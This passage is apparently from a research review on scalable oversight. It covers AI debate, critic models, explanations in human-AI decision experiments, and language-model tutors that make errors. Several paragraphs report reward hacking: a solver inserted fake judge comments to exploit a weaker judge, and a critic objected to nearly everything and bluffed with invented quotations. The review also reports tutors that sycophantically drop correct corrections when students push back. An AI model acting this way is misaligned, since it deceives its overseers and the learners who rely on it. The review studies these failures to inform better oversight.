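The two small changes at the bottom are not statistically significant. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points. In the three pairs that improved, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7.3 to 10 points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected hardly changed. Elasky and colleagues consider wrong approvals the more serious error in training, because approving a wrong solution rewards flawed reasoning, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

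They conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to check. This fits the argument that help with a single decision depends on verification. But neither condition held in the two pairs where debate didn't help, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters. The critic's first statement accounted for nearly all of the gain, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

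Training can weaken the asymmetry by rewarding critics for convincing the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge, for instance by inserting fake judge comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the same model also learned to act as a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without a critic, and stayed near its peak. Training on the known correct answers reached 77.3 per cent.

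The critic earned its reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was wrong. It learned to object almost every time, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. In early trials with no word limit, it won nearly every debate by writing at length, so the team capped its critiques at between 50 and 150 words.

The team also tried a weaker judge that gave only short verdicts, without reasoning first. The critic then started bluffing by inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply to the critic fixed much of this problem. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from extra rounds, but they tested debates without training. A reply probably matters more when the critic has learned to bluff and the judge is too weak to notice.

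### When people judge the debate

Both of those experiments used AI judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people as well as several AI models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions covered ten topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Each question offered a true statement and a false one of similar length and detail. Participants picked one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Another group questioned a single consultant, who defended either the true or the false statement.

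Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, which is statistically significant, and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after a consultancy, which is not. The debate group started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so even people who ignored the arguments and guessed again would have improved. Judging from the percentages, there were about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, and with groups of that size, the final difference of nine points could easily be due to chance. Debate probably helped, but the effect may be smaller than 16 points.

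Even after a debate, people chose the false statement more than 40 per cent of the time. Combining several people's votes worked better. When Carro and colleagues weighted the votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussing the debate in a group afterwards did not improve accuracy.

The results for AI judges were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though this could be chance, and a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The stronger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had little to gain. The comparison with people therefore depends more on who needed the information in the arguments than on who judges arguments better.

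### No test without the critic

None of these studies tested whether reviewers or judges became better at working alone. Saunders et al. and McAleese et al. compared people who had critiques with people who did not, but did not retest the first group without critiques. The judges in the experiments by Elasky et al. and Kenton et al. were fixed models, so they could not learn from one debate to the next.

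Carro and colleagues came closest. In one condition, people read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, after a debate about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6 per cent before the debate and 58.4 per cent after it. The 95 per cent interval for the second figure runs from 49 to 67 per cent, so the debate may have had no effect.

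Even a clear gain would have been limited evidence that debate teaches overseers. Someone who learns from one debate that supersonic airliners existed can answer both questions, but may be no better at judging the next debate, about quantum computers. One proposal in alignment research relies on overseers learning through debate, and these experiments cannot show whether they would.

They cannot show whether critiques teach code review either. A contractor who has seen the "/safedir" critique might look for the same mistake in the next program. Another who always starts from the critic's list might stop looking for other bugs, or learn to reject sound code because of a bug that CriticGPT invented. A later test without the critic could distinguish these outcomes if some programs contained the kinds of bug the critic had usually missed and others were sound but resembled those it had wrongly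 criticised.

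## Building styles: one set of explanations measured during and after use

Unlike the code-review studies, *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested people again after the AI's help had ended. The AI named a building's architectural style and could give reasons. Participants first used its explanations to help decide whether to accept its labels. They then labelled new buildings alone, which showed what they had learned.

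The experiment also covers a case the maze studies left out, in which the AI gives the right answer but the wrong reasons. The AI's label was always correct, and only the explanation varied.

The 160 participants, recruited online in the United States, first read correct descriptions of three building styles. Art Nouveau buildings have curving, plant-like lines, Art Deco buildings have angular vertical lines that end in steps, and Georgian buildings are strictly symmetrical. Participants then labelled six photographs alone. For the next 12 photographs, the researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups of 40. One group had no help, one saw the AI's label, one saw the label with a correct explanation, and one saw the label with a wrong explanation. Finally, everyone labelled six new photographs alone and described each style in their own words. The session took about 15 minutes.

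GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the explanations, which were at most three sentences long. For the wrong explanations, the researchers asked it to mislead people by using real elements of the picture. For instance, an explanation might correctly call a building Art Nouveau but give its symmetrical windows as the reason, although symmetry is a Georgian trait. The windows would be symmetrical in the photograph, so looking harder at it would not expose the mistake. To notice it, participants had to remember the style descriptions or reopen them with a button on the page. In the maze studies, by contrast, anyone could see when a line crossed a wall.

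### While the AI was helping

The table gives average scores in per cent. Someone guessing would score about 33 per cent on the photographs. The scores before help are calculated from the improvements the team reports. The last column shows ratings of how well people described the styles.

| Group | Alone, before | With help | Alone, after | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54.2 | 60.8 | 51.3 | 57.2 |
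| Label only | 51.7 | 87.9 | 65.4 | 62.4 |
| Label and wrong explanation | 52.1 | 86.0 | 63.3 | 54.6 |
| Label and correct explanation | 58.8 | 92.5 | 72.5 | 60.0 |

The AI was always right, so a participant's accuracy with its help was the share of photographs on which they agreed with it. The experiment can't measure overreliance because there were no wrong labels to accept. At this stage, a wrong explanation could do harm only by leading participants to reject a correct label.

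People with wrong explanations scored 6.5 percentage points lower than people with correct ones, a small difference of about three-quarters of a photograph out of 12. The p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect, was .021 after correction for several comparisons. People with wrong explanations scored only 1.9 points lower than people who saw the label alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most people kept the right label despite the false reason, much like people in earlier research who tried to reconcile a correct decision with its faulty explanation.

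Participants do not seem to have lost trust in the AI either. Average trust was 47.1 per cent with wrong explanations and 48.8 per cent with correct ones. However, it was 46.3 per cent in the group that never used the AI, so the ratings may mostly reflect people's general attitudes to AI. People found the task more demanding with wrong explanations than with correct ones, so some may have noticed that the explanations didn't fit.

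### Did the wrong explanations do lasting harm?

Spitzer and colleagues say they found a "misinformation effect", a term psychologists use when misleading information distorts someone's memory of an event. They write in the abstract that wrong explanations impaired people's "procedural knowledge", meaning their ability to do the task alone, but their tests do not establish this.

The researchers had predicted that people who saw wrong explanations would do worse in the final test. That group scored 2.1 percentage points below the group that saw only labels, or about an eighth of a photograph out of six, which was not a significant difference (p = .356). It scored 12 points above the group without AI. The researchers tested this second difference directly only for harm, but a regression that adjusted for workload and views of AI showed a significant benefit (p = .025).

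The gap between wrong and correct explanations was larger, at 9.2 points, or about half a photograph. Its p-value was .043 before correction for multiple comparisons and .085 afterwards, which is above the usual threshold of .05. Even the corrected value may be too low. It is double the original, which would be right for two comparisons, but the team lists three. With three, the Holm-Bonferroni correction they name would triple the smallest p-value, to about .13.

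The preprint, *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024), relied on the uncorrected figure and reported that the data supported its prediction. The journal version has the same accuracy figures but reports that the data did not support the prediction. Its abstract still claims that knowledge was impaired.

The groups' starting scores weaken the claim further. Before anyone saw an explanation, the group that later got correct ones scored 6.7 points higher than the group that got wrong ones. This head start accounts for most of the 9.2-point gap on the last test, and may also explain part of the gap while the AI was helping. From the first test to the last, people with correct explanations improved by 13.7 points, people with wrong ones by 11.2, and people who saw only labels by 13.8. By this measure, people learned no more from correct explanations than from labels alone.

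Subtracting the starting scores may overcorrect for the head start, because six photographs are a rough measure of skill and part of the head start was probably luck. The best estimate of the harm, compared with correct explanations, therefore lies between 2.5 and 9.2 points. The interval for the 2.5-point difference in improvement runs from 17 points worse with wrong explanations to 12 points better, so the experiment doesn't establish lasting harm to accuracy or rule out substantial harm.

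Spitzer and colleagues also point to the drop in accuracy when the AI's help ended, which was largest for people who had seen wrong explanations, at 22.7 points, compared with 20 points for people who had seen correct ones. But accuracy fell by 22.5 points for people who had seen only labels, so the wrong explanations added almost nothing to the drop. Anyone who loses access to an AI that is always right will probably do worse. Accuracy fell by 9.6 points even in the group without AI, perhaps because the last photographs were harder or people were getting tired.

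The stronger claim has already spread to other research. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), an experiment with several levels of correctness, cites the study as showing that wrong explanations impaired people's later performance without the AI. The paper is right that performance also suffered while the AI was helping, at least compared with correct explanations.

The most likely reason people learned despite false explanations is that they could still learn from the twelve photographs, which were correctly labelled. This result may not hold if the labels are wrong too. Spitzer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on medical diagnosis in which people who had received wrong advice from an AI later made the same kinds of error themselves.

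### Right labels for the wrong reasons

People's descriptions of the styles provide better evidence of harm. A language model compared these descriptions with correct ones and scored each from zero to five, and the researchers converted the averages to percentages. Two people also scored descriptions, and their scores agreed well with the model's (0.755 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

People who had seen wrong explanations scored 54.6 per cent, compared with 62.4 per cent for people who had seen only labels, a statistically significant difference after correction (p = .046). Their scores did not differ significantly from those of people with correct explanations (a 5.4-point gap, p = .104) or people without AI (a 2.6-point gap, p = .241). One result just below the significance threshold is modest evidence, especially as nobody described the styles at the start, so the groups may have differed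 from the beginning. But we would expect this result if some people picked up false reasons from the explanations.

Correct explanations did not improve the descriptions, and people who saw only labels scored slightly higher. Everyone had read a good account of each style at the start, so correct explanations could add little, but wrong ones could still confuse people about what they had read.

People given wrong explanations labelled more buildings correctly than people who had no AI, but they described the styles no better, and possibly worse. Spitzer and colleagues compare these people to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

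This can happen in at least two ways. People may learn to recognise a Georgian house by its overall look, without being able to list its features. When asked for a reason, they repeat what the AI told them, even though they didn't use it. Or they may use a false rule that happens to work on the test. For example, someone who has learned to identify Georgian buildings by their large windows will do well as long as the Georgian houses they see have the largest windows, but badly on a street of Art Deco shops with glass fronts.

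The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the researchers chose photographs that clearly showed each style. A better test would include buildings for which the false rule and the overall look suggest different labels. Only people who had learned the overall look would label these buildings correctly.

An overseer who relies on a false rule will make mistakes on unusual cases. One who has learned to recognize cases by how they look might sense that a label is wrong, but could dismiss that doubt if the AI gives a reason they believe. They would also struggle to explain to a colleague why they had overruled the AI.

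The experiment probably gives an incomplete picture of this risk. Participants spent only a few minutes with the AI, and each saw explanations that were all correct or all wrong. Real systems usually mix the two. A person might notice a long run of wrong explanations more easily than an occasional wrong one, but might also absorb them more thoroughly. Spitzer and colleagues recommend testing different mixtures and longer periods of use.

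### Birds: what experts notice

People who know a subject are more likely to recognise a false reason. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this with 136 people, many from birdwatching and conservation groups. They used a short identification test to divide the participants into 83 experts, who averaged 84 per cent, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39 per cent.

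Each person then identified 12 birds. For each bird, they first named the species without help, then saw the AI's answer with an explanation and could change their own answer. The AI was right about six of the birds. Three of its right answers and three of its wrong ones came with a correct explanation, and the rest came with a wrong one. Participants got no feedback between birds.

Some participants read a description of the bird's markings, while others saw three similar photographs. A wrong description contained a factual error, such as giving a grey head to a species that doesn't have one. In a wrong set of photographs, at least two of the three birds were not the species the AI had named.

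Non-experts could identify very few of these birds without help, so they depended heavily on the AI. The table shows how often they identified the birds correctly after seeing the AI's answer.

| Explanation | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 48.8% | 42.9% |
| Three photographs | 49.3% | 36.7% |

Someone who accepted every answer would have been right half the time. Non-experts who saw wrong photographs did much worse, so they must have rejected many of the AI's right answers.

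Experts did slightly better than the AI, with about 57 per cent accuracy for written descriptions and 55 per cent for photographs. Wrong photographs helped them when they had named the bird correctly and the AI then gave a wrong answer. They kept their own answer 57 per cent of the time if the photographs were wrong, but only 29 per cent of the time if the photographs were correct, meaning that all three showed the species the AI had wrongly named. Three matching photographs make the AI's mistake look well supported, while a mixed set gives an expert reason to doubt it. Errors in the written descriptions made no significant difference in this situation, perhaps because a single false detail is harder to notice than a mismatched bird.

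A visible flaw in an explanation was a reliable warning of a wrong answer in the mazes. With birds, wrong explanations were just as common with right answers as with wrong ones, so people who treated them as a warning also rejected good advice. Non-experts who had started with a wrong answer were 26 percentage points less likely to switch to the AI's right answer if the photographs in its explanation were wrong. For experts the difference was 16 points, though the evidence for it was weaker.

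A later paper, *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), is evidently a new analysis of the same data, because it reports the same number of experts and non-experts, the same test scores and the same accuracies. It adds a measure of whether people prefer to take in information as words or pictures. People who preferred words were right 63.5 per cent of the time with correct descriptions and 51.0 per cent with wrong ones. For people who preferred pictures, the figures were 50.0 and 44.1 per cent. These are small subgroups of the 69 people who read descriptions, and the statistical model did not confirm that the effect of wrong explanations on accuracy depended on preference.

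The new analysis also found no reliable overall effect of wrong explanations on accuracy, although it confirmed that they made people more likely to reject the AI's answers, both right and wrong. When the AI is right only half the time, these effects can largely cancel out. If it were right 95 per cent of the time, people would have far more right answers to reject, and the same suspicion would probably make them less accurate.

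*Explanations Considered Harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) found that misleading explanations could also turn people against correct advice on logic puzzles. The explanations influenced people so strongly that they did not check the advice itself, although a person can usually test an answer to a logic puzzle against the clues alone. Cabitza and colleagues call this influence the "XAI halo effect", because people's impression of the explanation carried over to the answer.

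Neither the bird study nor the puzzle study measured how well people could do the task alone afterwards. An expert who notices a mismatched bird is unlikely to learn a false marking from it, but a non-expert who rejects the AI's answer because of the mismatch might still remember the wrong bird.

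## Contrastive explanations: decision support designed to build skill

In the experiment on building styles, people improved no more with correct explanations than with labels alone. This may be because people who already have the answer have little need to think about the explanation. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested this idea in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, using three experiments on incidental learning, which is what people learn as a by-product of making decisions.

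Participants saw two meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one fact about food, such as avocados being high in fat. Every fact came up three times in a 24-question quiz, first to measure what people already knew, then with some form of help, and finally to measure what they had learned.

People had help from a simulated AI on some facts and no AI on others. The form of the help differed between experiments. After answering, people learned either just whether they were right, or whether they were right and why. The explanations were the same with and without the AI.

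The table gives results as a percentage of the possible improvement. For example, someone who goes from 50 to 75 per cent correct has made half of the possible improvement and scores 50. The first column of numbers covers the questions on which the AI helped, and the others cover the later test.

| Form of AI help | Benefit at the time | Learning: AI help | Learning: right or wrong only | Learning: right or wrong, and why |
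|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation before answering (251 people) | 34.1 | 20.6 | 18.9 | 32.5 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation (268 people) | 39.1 | 12.1 | 15.7 | 35.4 |
| Explanation without a recommendation (221 people) | 42.2 | 34.2 | 13.8 | 32.0 |

All three forms of AI help improved people's answers while they were using it. But only the explanation without a recommendation taught them significantly more than being told whether their answers were right. Gajos and Mamykina repeated that experiment with new participants and found the same pattern.

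They attribute the results to mental effort. People can choose a recommended meal without reading the explanation. If they see only the fact that milk contains a lot of carbohydrate, they have to work out which meal to choose, and may remember the fact as a result. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty point to similar findings in education, where producing an explanation can teach people more than receiving one.

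If this is right, using explanations to justify single decisions conflicts with using them to teach. A highlighted route helps a person check one maze because it saves effort, and for the same reason it probably teaches little about solving mazes.

The evidence for the effort account is indirect because the researchers measured learning rather than effort. A questionnaire about how much people enjoy demanding thinking gives the account some support. People who reported greater enjoyment learned more from the AI's explanation alone (38.8 against 25.5), but not from the help without AI.

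The second experiment is harder to explain by effort alone. People answered first and then saw the same explanation whether or not they had the AI, yet they learned almost three times as much without it. People without the AI knew for certain whether they had been right, while those with it got a recommendation from a system that the instructions described as usually right. One possibility Gajos and Mamykina raise is that people study a correction more closely than a second opinion.

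The AI's recommendations and explanations were always correct, so these experiments do not test flawed explanations, and participants had no AI mistakes to learn from. Gajos and Mamykina leave open how errors would affect people who see only an explanation. The risk could be higher for them, because they may better remember a false fact about avocados after reasoning carefully from it, and they see no recommendation that might conflict with it.

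### Explaining why the likely answer is worse

Withholding the recommendation isn't always practical, since people often use an AI system to get an answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested another approach in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. A contrastive explanation gives the reasons for choosing one option over a particular alternative. In their approach, the alternative is the answer the person would probably have given, so the explanation addresses their likely mistake.

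The task was to choose the best of seven exercises for each of several fictional people. One of these people, Natalie, is 62 and not very active, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The AI suggests pilates. A one-sided explanation lists all the reasons pilates suits her: its intensity, its benefits and its indoor group setting. The contrastive explanation notes that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, and then explains that pilates does more for flexibility.

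To predict what people would choose, the team first asked 20 online workers to pick exercises for five fictional people each. Each of these 100 choices implies six comparisons, because the worker preferred one exercise to the six others. The team then fitted a scoring formula to the 600 comparisons:

score = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₇m₇

Each m measures how well an exercise suits the person in one respect, such as whether it is too strenuous or takes place indoors. Each w is the weight people seem to give that respect. The predicted human answer is the exercise with the highest score, or the next highest if the AI has already suggested that one.

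A second set of weights came from an exercise scientist's judgements and determined the correct answers. To find the content of a contrastive explanation, the program used the expert's weights to calculate the difference between the two exercises in each respect:

difference = w × (m for the AI's suggestion − m for the alternative)

A positive difference is a reason to prefer the AI's suggestion. GPT-4 then turned these reasons into sentences.

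The formula's predictions were rough. It got 69 per cent of the comparisons right on choices the team had left out of the fitting, where guessing would get 50 per cent. It also predicted the choices of an average person, so everyone saw the same alternative for Natalie, whatever they had in mind.

The main experiment had 628 participants, all adults in the United States. They first chose exercises for five people without help, then for 14 people in one of the five conditions below, and finally for five new people, again without help. The simulated AI was right for ten of the 14. People in earlier trials had found the best exercise about 30 per cent of the time without help.

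| Condition | What people saw | Correct afterwards, alone | Wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No help | 32% | – |
| One-sided | The suggestion and all the reasons for it | 39% | 58% |
| Random alternative | A contrast with a randomly chosen exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Entered alternative | A contrast with the person's own answer, after they had given it | 43% | 59% |
| Predicted alternative | A contrast with the likely human answer, before they decided | 47% | 58% |

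After adjustment for how well people did at the start, those who saw the predicted alternative scored eight percentage points higher than those who saw one-sided explanations (p = .02 after correction for multiple comparisons). That is less than half a question out of five, but people had the AI's help for only 14 decisions. Seeing the alternative did not significantly reduce accuracy while the AI was helping: people were right 56 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent with one-sided explanations.

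The 15-point gain over people without AI is less certain. The team excluded people in the AI conditions who scored below 20 per cent or kept choosing the same exercise, but the paper describes no such rule for the group without AI. Removing careless participants from only some groups makes those groups look better. Comparisons between the AI conditions do not have this problem.

It is also unclear how much the prediction mattered. People learned six points more from contrasts with the predicted alternative than from contrasts with a random one, but this difference could be due to chance (p = .09). Contrasts with a person's own answer did not teach significantly more than one-sided explanations, even though that answer needs no predicting and so ought to be the ideal alternative. The experiment therefore shows that one kind of contrastive explanation works better than a one-sided one, but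 not that it works by correcting people's mistakes.

The results also do not fit neatly with the effort account. People who saw the predicted alternative learned more but did not rate the task as more mentally demanding, although a single question is a weak measure of effort. The meal explanations were already contrastive in a sense, since a reason to choose one of two meals is also a reason to reject the other. People still learned little from them when a recommendation was present. The exercise explanations may have taught more because they named the alternative, or because choosing among seven exercises leaves more to learn.

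### True facts in support of a wrong choice

For the four wrong suggestions, the AI proposed the exercise people were likely to choose by mistake and compared it with a worse one. In Natalie's case, it might have recommended resistance training over cycling because resistance training builds more muscle. This is true, but pilates would suit her better than either. People given these suggestions chose the best exercise only 14 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people without AI.

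Contrastive explanations did not reduce this overreliance. Buçinca and colleagues had thought a second option might make people consider more possibilities, but in this study the second option was always worse. Even people who first gave their own answer accepted 59 per cent of the wrong suggestions, perhaps because the explanation was a direct argument against their choice.

This is roughly the reverse of the experiment on building styles, where the labels were right and the reasons were wrong. Someone who accepts the AI's wrong suggestion of resistance training for Natalie can still learn that it builds muscle, and use that fact correctly for the next person. This may be why people learned from an AI that was wrong more than a quarter of the time. But the researchers did not separately measure what people learned from the wrong suggestions, so some people may also have picked up bad habits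 from them.

The experiment does not test false explanations. One researcher checked all the texts and found only occasional confusion about whether a character preferred to be indoors or outdoors. The team warns that a format that helps people learn true facts might also spread false ones, and recommends showing explanations only when the system is highly confident. This would not help with errors the system makes confidently.

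### Before or after the decision

The street-picture experiment by Förster and colleagues cannot show whether explanations teach more before or after a decision, because people received every explanation as feedback after they had chosen a city.

The explanations highlighted parts of the picture, such as the red brick typical of Hamburg. The researchers found these parts with LIME, a standard method that repeatedly alters pieces of a picture and estimates how much each one mattered to the AI's answer. They adjusted LIME to make the highlights stable and easy to interpret, but this does not guarantee that the highlights showed what the AI relied on.

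The reported gain in learning among less knowledgeable people is a gain in how much they thought they had learned. Across all participants, these ratings had almost no correlation with the number of cities people got right (0.06, where 1 would be a perfect match). Buçinca and colleagues similarly found no correlation between how competent people felt and how much they had learned. The highlights may still have taught people something, but self-ratings are poor evidence of it. The effect on the actual scores of more knowledgeable people was small and fell short of the usual threshold for significance.

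The AI was right about 88 per cent of the pictures in its test set, and participants never saw the true answer. A person who correctly chose Hamburg could see "Berlin" as feedback, with part of the picture highlighted as evidence. Förster and colleagues say they could not separate what people learned from correct and incorrect feedback. The experiment included explanations for some wrong answers, but it did not test the effect of flawed explanations.

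The exercise experiment provides better evidence on timing. People later scored 47 per cent when they saw the contrast before deciding and 43 per cent when they saw it after, a difference that could be due to chance. They felt less competent and less free to choose when they saw it after. Answering first did not help people learn more from the AI's help in the meal experiments either. Having to answer first may reduce overreliance in some tasks, but these studies provide no evidence that it is enough to make people learn.

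AI can also help earlier, during training. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 336 medical trainees a 25-minute workshop on lung scans, then asked them to classify 30 new scans as benign or malignant. They randomly assigned the trainees to have AI help during the workshop, during the classification task, during both or during neither. The AI outlined the suspicious spot, estimated the probability of cancer and listed features such as the spot's size and density. Among trainees who classified the new scans without AI, those who had seen its output in the workshop were right 71.0 per cent of the time, compared with 67.8 per cent for those who had not, a difference of about one scan in 30.

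In a second experiment with 240 other trainees, AI help with the first 15 scans improved accuracy on the next 15, which they classified alone. This conflicts with the simplest version of the effort account, because the AI's predictions gave the trainees a ready answer. Medical trainees may have had more reason to study the details than people taking a six-minute quiz about food. The AI also showed the trainees measurements they could connect with a diagnosis.

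The AI was right about 25 of the 30 scans. Trainees who had its help while classifying rejected its wrong answers about two-thirds of the time, whether or not they had also had its help in the workshop (66 and 67 per cent). He and colleagues argue that the workshop improved people's judgement of when to override the AI. But for wrong answers, they found a benefit only when they raised the probability at which they counted the AI as predicting cancer from the usual 50 per cent to 95. The workshop more clearly helped people accept correct answers.

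The AI workshop also had a drawback that individual scores do not show. He and colleagues simulated panels of three trainees who classified scans by majority vote. Compared with panels whose errors were independent, shared errors lowered accuracy by 6.4 percentage points for panels from the AI workshop and 5.1 points for panels without any AI. The AI-trained panels were still more accurate overall, but a second overseer adds less protection if both have learned from the same system. This experiment does not test flawed explanations either, because He and colleagues did not vary whether the outlines or measurements were correct.

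### Learning the AI's mistakes

Two other experiments with medical students, which used AI advice rather than explanations, show more directly what people can learn from an AI that is wrong. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) describes one in which 86 students practised a diagnostic task with or without a simulated AI. The AI's advice was right for most cases but consistently wrong for one difficult type.

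When the students later worked alone, those who had used the AI misjudged 26 per cent of the cases of that type, compared with 1 per cent for the others. They also repeated the mistake on new, ambiguous cases, choosing the category the AI had favoured 76 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the others. On the remaining cases they made almost no errors, while the other students misjudged 2 per cent. An overall score could therefore have hidden the damage if the difficult type had been rare.

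Feedback might prevent this, and the other experiment, with 289 students, allows a partial test. Some students got only the AI's advice, while others also learned after each case whether they and the AI had been right. Later, without the AI, the students given feedback were right about 56 per cent of the cases that depended on a hidden diagnostic sign, compared with 48 per cent for those given only advice.

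Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues re-analysed the data and doubt that this shows better diagnosis. The correct answer to every case with the hidden sign was "positive", so students could have improved on those cases by giving that answer more often. On the other cases, the students with feedback scored 74 per cent, against 78 for the other group. Overall, the two groups scored almost the same, at 66.3 and 65.3 per cent.

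## Tutors that give wrong explanations

In the experiments on meals, exercises and medical diagnosis, people learned from an AI system while it helped them make decisions. Tutoring software exists only to teach, and researchers have been building it since the 1970s. An intelligent tutoring system gives a student problems, checks each step of her work, and shows a hint when she makes a mistake or asks for help.

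Suppose a student has to solve 3x + 5 = 20. The system's designers have written down the steps that lead to the answer, beginning with subtracting 5 from both sides, and listed common mistakes, such as adding 5 to the right-hand side. The system compares each line the student enters with this expert model. If she writes 3x = 15, she can continue. If she writes 3x = 25, which matches a listed mistake, the system shows the hint for that mistake. It also keeps estimating which skills she has mastered and uses the estimate to choose the next problem.

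A traditional tutoring system seldom gives a wrong explanation because it only shows hints that a person wrote in advance. Other people can check those hints, and correcting one fixes it for every student. *Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025) reports 100 per cent accuracy for a traditional algebra tutor, but the comparison used the tutor's own solutions as the answer key, so the tutor could not have scored lower.

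Writing a tutor's feedback in advance takes a lot of work because developers have to anticipate every mistake. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) call this the "authoring problem" in *Turning Errors into Successes*. Language models remove most of this work because they can respond to unforeseen mistakes in almost any subject, but nobody checks their responses before students read them. Tiffany Li (2025), in *Towards the effective and responsible use of imperfect NLP-generated learning content*, describes this as a shift from expert-written rules to knowledge that software extracts from data. She warns that the newer teaching material is much more likely to contain errors.

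### How often language-model tutors are wrong

Gupta and colleagues tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. People posing as students asked each model for help with the same 30 algebra problems and told it to guide them without giving the answer. Two reviewers rated 90 per cent of the 150 dialogues as good tutoring. The final answer was right in 88.6 per cent of the dialogues, but only 56.6 per cent were entirely correct. Some dialogues reached the right answer through wrong steps, and in others the model rejected a correct step or answer.

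The best model, GPT-4o, made no mistakes in 75 per cent of its dialogues. GPT-4 managed this in only 47 per cent, although the reviewers rated 93 per cent of its dialogues as good tutoring, so clear and encouraging teaching did not show that a lesson was accurate. These percentages are rough, because the reviewers' totals imply that they disagreed about at least 18 dialogues.

Other studies report much lower error rates, partly because they count different things. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, checked 2,389 pieces of feedback that GPT-4 wrote on a practice statistics exam at the University of Munich. Although the model had the lecturers' solutions, about 7 per cent of its feedback contained an error or something likely to mislead a beginner. This rate is per message and the algebra figure is per dialogue, so the two results are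 closer than they look. If each message independently had a 7 per cent chance of containing an error, 52 per cent of ten-message dialogues would contain at least one.

More recent models seem to make fewer mistakes. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 900 real conversations with 35 chatbots that college teachers had set up, mostly for their students. A language model, which the team had first checked against human judgements, found incorrect content in 10.1 per cent of the conversations. Many of these chatbots answered questions about a course or helped with a task instead of teaching mathematics step by step, so the improvement since the algebra study is hard to measure.

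*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the learning platform Eedi, reports the lowest error rate. In a trial with 165 pupils at five British schools, a Google model trained for teaching drafted 3,617 messages to pupils who had got a mathematics question wrong. Human tutors approved, edited or replaced each draft before the pupil saw it, and the team counted five factual errors, or 0.1 per cent. The model's instructions included the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it, which made the task easier. The tutors also looked for errors only among the 926 drafts they had changed, so the count omits any errors they missed in the drafts they approved.

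The tutors in this trial were overseers, and checking drafts one at a time seems to have taught them something. Three of the five tutors interviewed said they had learned new ways to question pupils or explain a topic. The trial did not test whether this improved their own tutoring.

Language models are especially unreliable at judging a student's reasoning. In *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to assess single steps in logic proofs. The steps came from other runs of the same models playing students, and a complete map of the valid proofs showed which steps were right. The models almost always recognised the best next step. However, they often rejected valid but roundabout steps and often approved wrong ones. Giving them the expert's solution did not solve the problem.

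Approving a wrong step is probably the more harmful of these two errors because it gives the student no reason to recheck the step. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a study of feedback in statistics courses, cites earlier research that found harm from this kind of error and explained it the same way.

Students can also cause the error by disputing a tutor's correction, and those who most need correcting may be the most likely to talk the tutor out of it. TUM's *Why AI Tutors Need Corrective Courage* describes a position paper by Enkelejda Kasneci and Gjergji Kasneci on tutors that correct a misconception, then withdraw the correction when the student pushes back, for instance by citing a teacher's notes.

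### Mistakes as teaching material

Teachers have long used wrong solutions on purpose. A worked example is a problem with its full solution written out, and some contain a mistake for the student to find or explain. With 3x + 5 = 20, the example might add 3x and 5 to get 8x = 20, and the student has to say why this isn't allowed. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, by Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, cites algebra research in which working with and correcting wrong solutions led to a deeper understanding of the concepts than studying only correct ones.

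This result does not transfer easily to a language model's accidental errors. A deliberately wrong example contains a mistake that students tend to make, so correcting it removes a misconception they may already have. The student also knows that the example contains a mistake. A model's accidental error may be unrelated to how students think, and the model states it as confidently as everything else.

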